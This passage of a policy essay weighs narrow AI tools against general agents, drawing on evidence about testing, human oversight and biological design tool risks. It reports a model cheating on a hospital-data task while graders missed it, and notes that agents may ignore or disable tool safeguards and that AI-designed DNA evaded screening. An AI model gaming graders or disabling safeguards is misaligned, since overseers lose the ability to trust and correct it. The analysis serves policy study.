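For a product in wide use, this is still a weak guarantee. A failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures in a million uses, and showing a rate below one in a million takes three million clean trials. The Future of Life Institute points to American nuclear power plants, which can operate only if a study puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Engineers can't run a reactor for three million years to check this, so they have to calculate the risk, for example from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. For AI systems that act on their own, Aguirre similarly wants a number for how likely a failure is and a reason to believe it. A neural network doesn't have separate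 parts like these whose failure rates can be combined, so for now much of the evidence has to come from trials.

The rule of three applies to agents as much as to narrow tools, but trials are more informative when the task is limited. AlphaFold's blind test had a right answer for each protein, and nobody could have trained the network on those answers. The test cases were also the kind biologists would later ask about.

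An agent's jobs are longer and more varied than a narrow tool's. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it finishes a 100-step job without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). To finish 99.9% of such jobs without error, it could fail at only about one step in 100,000. A tester would need 300,000 error-free steps, or 3,000 error-free jobs, to support that.

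Computers can run the 3,000 jobs in parallel, but someone has to choose jobs that resemble what customers will ask for next year and judge whether each one went well. Choosing and judging the jobs may be harder than running them.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The 37% figure assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the next, which is rarely true of an agent. Repairing errors raises the chance of finishing, but an agent that starts from a false assumption may get every later step wrong. If errors aren't independent, an average of 99% per step is compatible with any success rate from zero to 99%. The rate is zero if every 100-step job contains exactly one bad step, and 99% if all the bad steps fall in one job out of 100. So 37% is a useful warning about long jobs, but it doesn't predict how any particular agent will perform.

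Test cases for narrow tools may not be independent either. Three thousand scans from one hospital's machine mostly show how a program performs on that machine. If a test set contains only 30 distinct situations, each repeated 100 times with trivial changes, it is about as informative as 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearer 10% than 0.1%. Attackers also break the independence assumption, because they look for inputs that make the tool fail instead of drawing them at random.

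Wide deployment adds another problem, because every copy of a program has the same faults. Ten thousand doctors make different mistakes on different days, but if they all rely on one program, a bad update could mislead all of them on the same morning. This could happen even if the program's average failure rate is lower than the doctors' own.

The rule of three also depends on testers noticing every failure. If they catch only half, 3,000 trials with no observed failures support a failure rate below 0.2%, not 0.1%. In the hospital data case, Forlini reports that the automated grader did not consistently flag the model's behaviour and marked some of its responses correct. She also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who argued that OpenAI's graders had probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which would make the model more likely to cheat again.

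A narrow tool's failures are often easier to see. A predicted protein structure can be compared with the measured one, while checking an agent's work can mean reading hundreds of commands. But a narrowly defined task doesn't guarantee that failures will be easy to see. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, yet a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to do it reliably enough. Testers also can't limit what happens on the road. The claim that narrow tools are easier to test therefore holds best for tools that meet a limited range of situations.

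### The benefits without general agents

The Future of Life Institute says that tools can deliver almost all the benefits of AGI, such as safer roads, better cancer diagnosis and new medicines. Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" without AGI. He argues that physics and medicine already have expert researchers and need better instruments. He adds that AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so a narrow system can be very good without being very large.

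AlphaFold is strong evidence that narrow tools can suit problems like predicting protein structure. Biologists had stated that problem precisely, had decades of measured structures for the network to learn from, and could check the answers. Other problems with those features may well suit narrow tools too. AlphaFold is weaker evidence about work where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like, such as deciding which disease mechanism to study.

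Supporters of tools have also tried to describe the future they want in detail. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents a "Tool AI" scenario for 2035, in which developers scale up controllable systems that assist people and have limited ability to act alone. Foresight is a non-profit that promotes new technologies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario, drawing on interviews with experts, including Aguirre. Foresight presents it as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction.

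Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this tool-based future, at least for the near term. But one of the project's organisers, commenting on Foresight Institute's announcement, wrote that people saw it as "mostly interim" and liked it because it kept the option of building AGI later, when society was better prepared. The organiser thought reactions might have been very different if the question had been about using only tools forever. Another participant reported that only one of 39 respondents to a poll on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents, though that question implied a permanent ban. A tool-based future appeals to some well-informed people, but the scenario doesn't test whether the benefits would arrive.

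A general system has overtaken specialised ones in mathematics, which is some evidence against the claim. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind built for mathematics, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of that year's six.

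The problems change every year, so one more solution is weak evidence by itself. But general models have since solved some research-level problems, as GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score shows, so narrow systems are not always better, even in specialised subjects. People with better narrow tools might still achieve as much as general models.

These results are weaker evidence against keeping AI away from outside systems. A model can produce a proof without making payments or entering anyone's servers, and the proof has no effect on the world until people use it. Aguirre would allow general, capable combinations of components as long as people can monitor and strictly control the whole. A team of agents without access to outside systems, whose output a computer can check, might come close to meeting that condition. But few fields outside mathematics and software have such a reliable way to check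 an answer. A new drug, for example, still has to go through trials on people.

The economic estimates are much less certain. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do people's jobs and, from some year between 2026 and 2030, produce more of themselves. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about the technology.

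| | Average yearly growth | Average size of the economy in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 3.68 |

On these figures, tools deliver only a small part of the possible growth, which contradicts the Future of Life Institute's claim of "almost all". But the assumptions produce much of the gap. The human population and its ideas limit growth in Tool World, which is why Sytsma calls the result "unsurprising". The most influential number in the model is how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, which he classes as highly speculative. An AI researcher counts as at most 0.9 of a human one in Tool World, but as at least one, and possibly many more, in Agent World. The table is better read as an illustration of what agents might add if they worked extremely well than as a measurement of what tools can't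 do.

Sytsma also assumes in his model that agents are safe and do what people want. He therefore estimates separately that safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the yearly output of the 2025 economy to justify choosing tools anyway, depending on the planner's attitude to risk. He considers this "relatively modest" compared with a possible catastrophe. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

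For the least cautious planner in Sytsma's report, Tool World would need 23% more output to be as attractive as Agent World. That planner values output in proportion to its square root, so by a rough calculation the two would tie if Agent World had about a 10% chance of producing nothing (1 divided by the square root of 1.23 is 0.90). The calculation counts only economic output up to 2045 and puts no separate value on human lives. Someone who cares mainly about growth and thinks the risk is far below 10% would choose agents, while a more cautious person would switch to tools at a much lower risk.

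A larger economy also doesn't mean most people are better off. Aguirre cites work by economist Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as machines take over more parts of each job, then collapse once machines can replace the whole worker. If that is right, workers could be better paid with tools than with general agents, even if the economy were smaller.

Aguirre accepts that choosing tools would delay cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost". Under Sytsma's model, the loss could be large. In the middle of his range, having agents that can multiply a year sooner is worth about 60% of a year's output. Aguirre argues that medical advances would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society. He also argues that rushing may leave no second chance, while people who wait can still build AGI once they know how to make it safe, and almost everyone will share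 in the rewards.

The length of the delay in building general agents matters a great deal, because people who die of a curable disease in the meantime would not share in the later benefits. The argument for waiting also depends on other developers doing the same. If one country restricts itself to tools while its rivals build general agents, it gives up the growth those agents would bring and still faces much of the danger.

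## Does keeping a person in charge make AI assistance safer in practice?

The case for tools assumes that the person left to make the decision will catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. Researchers have tested that assumption in hundreds of experiments, and recently in large trials in hospitals and schools. It holds in some kinds of work and fails badly in others.

A reviewer can go wrong by accepting a wrong output or by overruling a right one. Suppose a tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but changes a share *f* of its right answers to wrong ones. After review, the share of right answers is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c. The reviewer improves on the tool only if the share of cases corrected, (1 − a)c, is greater than the share made wrong, af.

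If the tool is right 80% of the time and the reviewer corrects half its errors, review can raise accuracy by 10 percentage points. The reviewer would cancel that gain by wrongly changing one in eight correct answers. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer can add only half a point, and wrongly changing about one correct answer in 200 cancels it.

So checking gets harder as the tool improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. The reviewer probably also catches a smaller share of errors, because the remaining errors tend to be hard for people to see, and someone who has just accepted 99 good answers has little reason to suspect the next one. But the formula counts every error equally. A reviewer who makes some routine answers wrong but reliably stops the disastrous ones may lower the accuracy and still make the system safer.

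### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on it in medical diagnosis. In experiments, people reading medical images were much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had training in AI literacy. Sánchez treats these results as signals that need confirming, since each comes from a single study or a limited design.

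He also points out that older instruments, such as a laboratory analyser, give the doctor a number to interpret, while an AI system gives an interpretation, which becomes part of the doctor's own reasoning. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may not give a fully separate opinion.

Some faults don't show up in individual cases. Researchers independently tested a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis as higher-risk only 63% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Staff had not detected the problem in routine use, because each doctor sees only some of a model's predictions and a wrong risk score for one patient looks much like bad luck.

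People can also trust a tool too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Automation bias can't explain this result, because physicians who simply accepted GPT-4's answers would have scored higher. However, this was only one trial, on written cases and with a model that is now old.

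### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

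Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

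These two findings are compatible. People perform better when they have a tool that is better than they are, but they misjudge when to follow it, so together they do worse than the tool would alone. Which row matters depends on whether the tool could run alone. AI assistance usually helps if a person has to make the decision anyway, but if the tool could run alone, putting a person in charge may make the results worse on average.

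The second row calls for caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an employer may not know in advance which one that is. The experiments measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so the figures reflect general performance and provide little evidence about rare, serious errors. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers personally checked only 30 papers at each stage.

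Still, the shortfall persists with generative AI, which is far more flexible than the systems in the earlier experiments. Dividing the work seems to help, since human-AI combinations did better against both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

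### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for AI assistance comes from the MASAI trial, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk mammograms to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

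Sánchez reports the results for all 105,934 participants. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, a difference of about one cancer for every 700 women. Their reading workload fell by 44%.

The completed trial checked whether AI-supported screening missed more cancers by counting "interval" cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for being no worse than screening without AI. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups.

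Experts differ on what the extra detections mean. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez is more cautious because the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. His caution seems right, although the type of cancer found is encouraging.

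MASAI shows that people and AI can work well together, but it is weaker evidence that human checking itself helps. No group had its images read by AI alone, so the trial can't show what the radiologists contributed. It also cut human readings by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1, so most mammograms had one human reader instead of two, and detection still improved.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs enough skill to notice when the tool is wrong, and using the tool may weaken that skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the video as the doctor works. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, cited by Sánchez, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of colonoscopies with the software and 40.4% without it.

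A 2025 Polish study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without this kind of software, some before their clinics introduced AI and some after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a loss of about a fifth. Changes in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods could account for some of the drop. Sánchez classes this study as a signal too.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

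| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among the less experienced doctors while they had the software. It was unclear whether they lost or kept any skill afterwards, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

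The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the unadjusted confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish drop. The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors counted larger polyps of any type. Loss of skill remains plausible, but nobody has established how common or lasting it is.

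Beginners may face a different problem, which is that they can fail to learn a skill in the first place. The evidence is mixed here too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

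### Assisted and driverless cars

Driving allows a comparison between software that a person supervises and software that works alone. Partial automation, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. This looks safer than software working alone, since it has both a machine and a person.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States (IIHS, 2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its researchers studied BMW and Nissan cars with several levels of equipment. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither. Rogues that also had partial automation had 62% fewer, but the reduction was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would get little use from the system. Better headlights on the more expensive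 cars probably explained part of the additional reduction.

These cars date from 2013 to 2019, and the data don't show whether the automation was on when a car crashed. Newer systems may be better, but they still depend on the driver's attention. In each of two fatal crashes in 2024, a Ford running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. Three people died in total. The NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. Ford's driver monitoring had also failed to detect glances away from the road, and it couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

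IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, the taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers in the same places. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

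Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark, or about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the government, and the insurers' independent analysis is consistent with its findings.

| Arrangement | Who drives | Who watches for mistakes | Evidence |
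|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Person | Software | Clear reduction in crashes |
| Partial automation | Software, for steering and speed | Person | No clear benefit beyond emergency braking |
| Driverless taxi | Software | Nobody in the car | Far fewer crashes than human drivers |

Emergency braking and partial automation both combine a person with software, but emergency braking has the software do the monitoring, while partial automation leaves it to the driver. Unlike software, a driver gets bored during thousands of miles in which nothing happens. IIHS describes the monotony of supervision as a cause of attention fatigue. A driver who has stopped paying attention may have only a second or two to understand what has gone wrong.

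None of these studies directly compares driverless taxis with assisted cars. Drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, which Waymo's human benchmark leaves out. Waymo also runs its own fleet in a few cities, under conditions it has chosen. The studies therefore don't show that removing the driver from a BlueCruise car would make it safer. Doing so would very likely make it much less safe, because BlueCruise can't handle many ordinary traffic situations.

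A narrow autonomous system can still be safer than an assistive one when developers build it to do the whole task and have enough data to test it. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. In a trial of 900 people, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. It met the targets its developers had agreed for approval, but the trial didn't test whether adding a specialist would have helped.

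### Students and AI tutors

In education, a correct AI answer can still do harm, because the student was supposed to learn how to produce it. Two trials from 2026 seem to have opposite results on whether a person stays in charge of the *thinking*.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone. They randomly assigned 48 mathematics classrooms, with 1,763 students, to normal lessons or to lessons that used Gemini's "Guided Learning" feature half the time. Teachers introduced each topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside firm developed and administered. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to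 0.49. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained most.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports an experiment with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. They also participated much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions.

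Comparing Sierra Leone with Maryland doesn't establish that the teachers made the difference. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the sessions, and 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, while only 2% contained direct solutions. In Maryland, students used the assistant when they liked, and about 74% of their requests sought information, explanations or solutions.

But students' use of AI may not have caused the Maryland result. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and many of those did so once. If those students caused the entire drop in average grades, their grades would have fallen by roughly 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 divided by 0.15), which is not believable. The instructors or their classes may have differed in some other way,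 which can easily happen by chance with 15 instructors on each side. Bartanen also notes that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, so the trial was not much of a test of AI tutoring.

A larger trial better supports the idea that design matters. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped instructors build AI aids for their own classes, including role-play exercises and coaches that ask questions. Among the 7,200 students in the trial, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations compared with classes that had to wait a term for the aids. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they received an answer. That requirement is a likely but unproven reason for the gains, because the trial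 was too small to show which designs worked best.

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who were allowed to use off-the-shelf AI while studying an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger harm, but it compares AI users with non-users among 26,000 Chinese students. The gap may only reflect that students who were already struggling were more likely to use AI.

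### When a person can catch errors

Independent information is probably the most important condition. A reviewer who has only the tool's own output can check little beyond whether it sounds right. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast-screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so its mistakes could not influence their readings. The AI acted as a third reader, and any image it scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. Sánchez similarly suggests that doctors should form their own hypotheses before looking at the AI's answer, although he found no direct test of this.

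The reviewer must also be skilled enough to know when to disagree with the tool. In a trial with 165 students at five UK secondary schools, expert tutors supervised online mathematics sessions and revised each message that Google's tutoring model drafted until they were happy to send it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that 66.2% of students tutored this way then solved new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% of those with human tutors alone. The tutors knew the subject well enough to write the messages themselves, unlike many people who turn to a tool for an answer.

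The time a person has to respond and the number of decisions they must check also matter, but the evidence is less direct because none of these trials varied either one separately. The UK tutors could rewrite a message before any student saw it, while a BlueCruise driver has to react before the car reaches the obstacle. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 outputs needs more than eight hours, and if the tool is right 99% of the time, they spend those hours looking for about ten errors. MASAI suggests a better use of people's attention, since the software assigned a second reader to the riskiest images and saved effort on the rest.

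People who supervise general agents often lack several of these conditions. A programmer reviewing a day of an agent's work may not have time to read every command, and may have little to go on besides the agent's own summary. Claude Code's users approve a high proportion of its requests, but this doesn't show whether they check properly, because most of the requests may deserve approval. A law that requires human oversight doesn't show whether reviewers check properly either. An organisation could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs, then counting how many they catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

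## Can a narrow tool contribute to a catastrophe?

Human review protects people only when the reviewer wants to prevent harm. If a tool leaves every decision to its user and that user is an attacker, the attacker decides how to use the output, and checking it carefully makes the tool more useful to them.

Narrowness limits how many kinds of harm a tool can do, but not how bad each one is. A program that designs poisons can be as narrow as a chess engine, but its subject makes it dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a model built to discover drugs. Researchers changed its objective so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, which left it just as narrow, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, both known and new. A list of candidates is still far from a weapon, because someone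 has to make the substance and deliver it.

Software that searches for security flaws raises the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the evidence for policymakers, says that defenders and attackers use many of the same methods, so broad restrictions could slow down defence. Defenders also hesitate to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check their quality. Attackers have less reason to wait, since a tool that fails half the time may still get them into a system.

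Biology is probably the clearest case. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots, which have had most of the attention. They are also fairly small. The largest training runs for biology-specific models used about a hundredth of the computation of leading general models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. A rule that sorts systems by size, or by how many of Aguirre's three properties they have, could therefore put a dangerous biological tool in a tier with lighter requirements.

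### How researchers rated the leading tools

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated these tools in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools by searching the literature and asking experts. They judged that 367 of these might have leading capabilities, and picked 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and possible misuses. They then scored each tool on how much its abilities could help someone do harm, and on how mature and available it was, and combined the scores into one rating.

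| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Act |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several tools rated Red, or high concern, have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. Vaccine designers need the same predictions, so removing the dangerous function would also remove the useful one.

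Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Anyone can download and change such a tool, and its developers can't recall it. Chan and colleagues also report that 82.5% of the 57 tools in the index had at least one open component, and they found no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and how accessible it was. Developers of the riskier tools were therefore not noticeably more cautious about releasing them. A weak correlation could easily be missed in a sample of 57, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

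Few developers of biological AI tools build in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. Epoch AI later counted 1,196 models and found documented safeguards for 3.2%, but over half of the models with safeguards were leading general language models. Excluding those language models, the share was 1.4%.

Those percentages overstate the problem in one respect, because many biological tools only label or display existing data and may not need a safeguard. The share among Red tools would be more informative, but neither count uses those ratings. The percentages also understate the problem, because Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards work, and users can remove some of them from a tool whose parameters are public.

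### What the ratings don't show

The researchers rated what each tool can do and how easy it is to get. They did not estimate how likely anyone is to use it in an attack. A Red rating doesn't mean that anyone has used the tool in an attack, or that an attack with it would succeed.

The researchers picked the 57 tools partly for their misuse potential, so the finding that 23% were of high concern does not extend to all biological tools. The 13 Red tools make up about 1% of the 1,131, although some of the unrated tools might also have been rated Red. Availability also counts towards the rating, which partly explains why such a high share of the Red tools are open.

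Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because the public index doesn't name the tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid showing attackers which tools to look for. This seems reasonable, but it means readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement.

Laboratory evidence suggests that turning an AI design into a weapon is still difficult. Scientists have used AI to design complete virus genomes and produced 16 working viruses from them, but these viruses infect only bacteria. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in tests. AI designs often fail, so someone with laboratory skills has to test them to find the ones that work.

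Those skills are hard to get from a chatbot. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 participants in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks, although novices who used them made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. On computer-based tasks, however, another study found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Critics argue that hands-on experience matters less than the laboratory evidence suggests, and the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old.

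Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues doubted the whole line of argument. Their review, first posted in December 2024, found that studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative. AI tools have since improved a great deal, and the bacterial viruses show that genome design can work. But evidence is still lacking for the last and hardest steps, from a working design to an actual attack.

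### Agents that can operate the tools

Until recently, many biological design tools were hard to use, which offered some protection. A user had to know which tool suited the problem, prepare the data in the right format, run the tool by typing commands and interpret the results. They often had to write software to connect one tool to the next. A person without training in both biology and computing could get stuck at any of these steps.

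A general agent can potentially do this work for them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, distinguishes two effects. Agents may lower the barrier to entry by choosing tools, fixing errors and translating between plain language and the tool's technical inputs. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts combine tools in ways that would otherwise be impractical. An agent can lower the barrier just by making existing abilities easier to reach, without advancing biology.

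A tool's risk can rise without any change to the tool. A developer may release a tool that only specialists can run, and a new agent may then let far more people use it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly traces the risk to the combination of general models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, each of which is useful by itself.

Direct tests suggest that agents can do part of the expert's job. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven leading language models. When asked which tool performs a certain function, many of the agents were right about 80% of the time. All seven were less accurate when the questions described a realistic design problem. The researchers then had the agents run two tools that the Global Risk Index had marked as high priority. Most could do at least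 some of the work, but not consistently, and they often failed because they mishandled data.

Adding more biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so an expert might struggle to predict which instructions an agent needs. The closed models, which run on their developers' computers, also often refused risky questions, or a filter blocked them. That protection disappears if an attacker can use a capable open-weight model instead.

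Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and did not check whether the agents' protein designs would function. Their tests cover the early part of the process, where agents already look useful, but leave out the physical part, where people still struggle. The Frontier Model Forum also presents its concerns as preliminary, and much of its brief is about what agents "may" do. The Forum's members build these agents, so they have little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

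This evidence partly supports a policy of spreading tools and restricting general agents, because without a capable agent, many attackers would still need an expert. But the policy would have to keep such agents away from attackers for as long as the open tools exist, which in practice means indefinitely.

### Guardrails and their cost to research

*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, by Carter and Wheeler, draws on interviews with more than 20 experts and proposes several ways to protect these tools. Other biosecurity researchers want checks when someone orders DNA. The table lists likely costs, since the proposals are mostly untested.

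| Guardrail | How it works | Main weakness | Likely cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Developers check who the users are and why they need the tool | It can't reach tools that are already public | Delays, especially for scientists outside well-known institutions |
| Restricted data | Developers leave out data on viruses and toxins, or data holders share it only with approved scientists | Someone with the data can retrain an open model | Weaker tools for work on vaccines and treatments |
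| Screening of designs | Software flags or refuses risky requests and results | Users can remove it from an open tool | False alarms on legitimate work |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers check each sequence, and often the customer, before making the DNA | Some dangerous sequences may not look like known ones | Extra time and expense for suppliers and laboratories |

Managed access can set different rules for different users. A framework from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, combines levels of risk, tiers of access and checks on whether a user is legitimate. For example, a student might use a low-risk function without registering, while anyone using a function that redesigns parts of viruses would have to prove that they have a suitable laboratory and project.

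Restrictions on data involve a harder trade-off. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes a RAND report from August 2026 that recommends nine measures, including protection for sensitive biological data. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that biological data is open because the field exists to make discoveries and save lives. She would keep building large datasets but set tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists could use the parts most open to misuse. Vaccine researchers need those same parts, so delays in getting access could also lead to deaths.

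Carter and Wheeler also suggest that design software could attach a cryptographically signed record to each design, showing how the customer arrived at the sequence. A DNA supplier could use this record to judge the customer's intentions. The records would be most useful if honest users adopted them widely, because an order without one would then stand out.

The Frontier Model Forum thinks safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. An agent might also rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open software, which would weaken managed access. The Forum therefore wants safeguards in the general model, the scaffold that runs it and the laboratory supply chain, as well as in the tool.

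DNA screening has an advantage over the software measures because it doesn't depend on which program produced the design. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it. But screening often compares orders with known dangerous sequences, and Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found AI-generated sequences that got past it. The finding led to better detection methods. According to the Forum, the upgraded software catches some disguised sequences but will need regular updates.

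Not every tool needs the same controls. A rule for tools like the 13 Red ones wouldn't affect most of the software biologists use, and a scientist who looks up a protein in AlphaFold's database would probably never notice it. Deciding which new tools belong on the list is harder. RAND calls existing assessments mostly static, and it is developing an observatory that would rate new tools continuously. It also plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate their own tool's risk.

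### Harms from ordinary use

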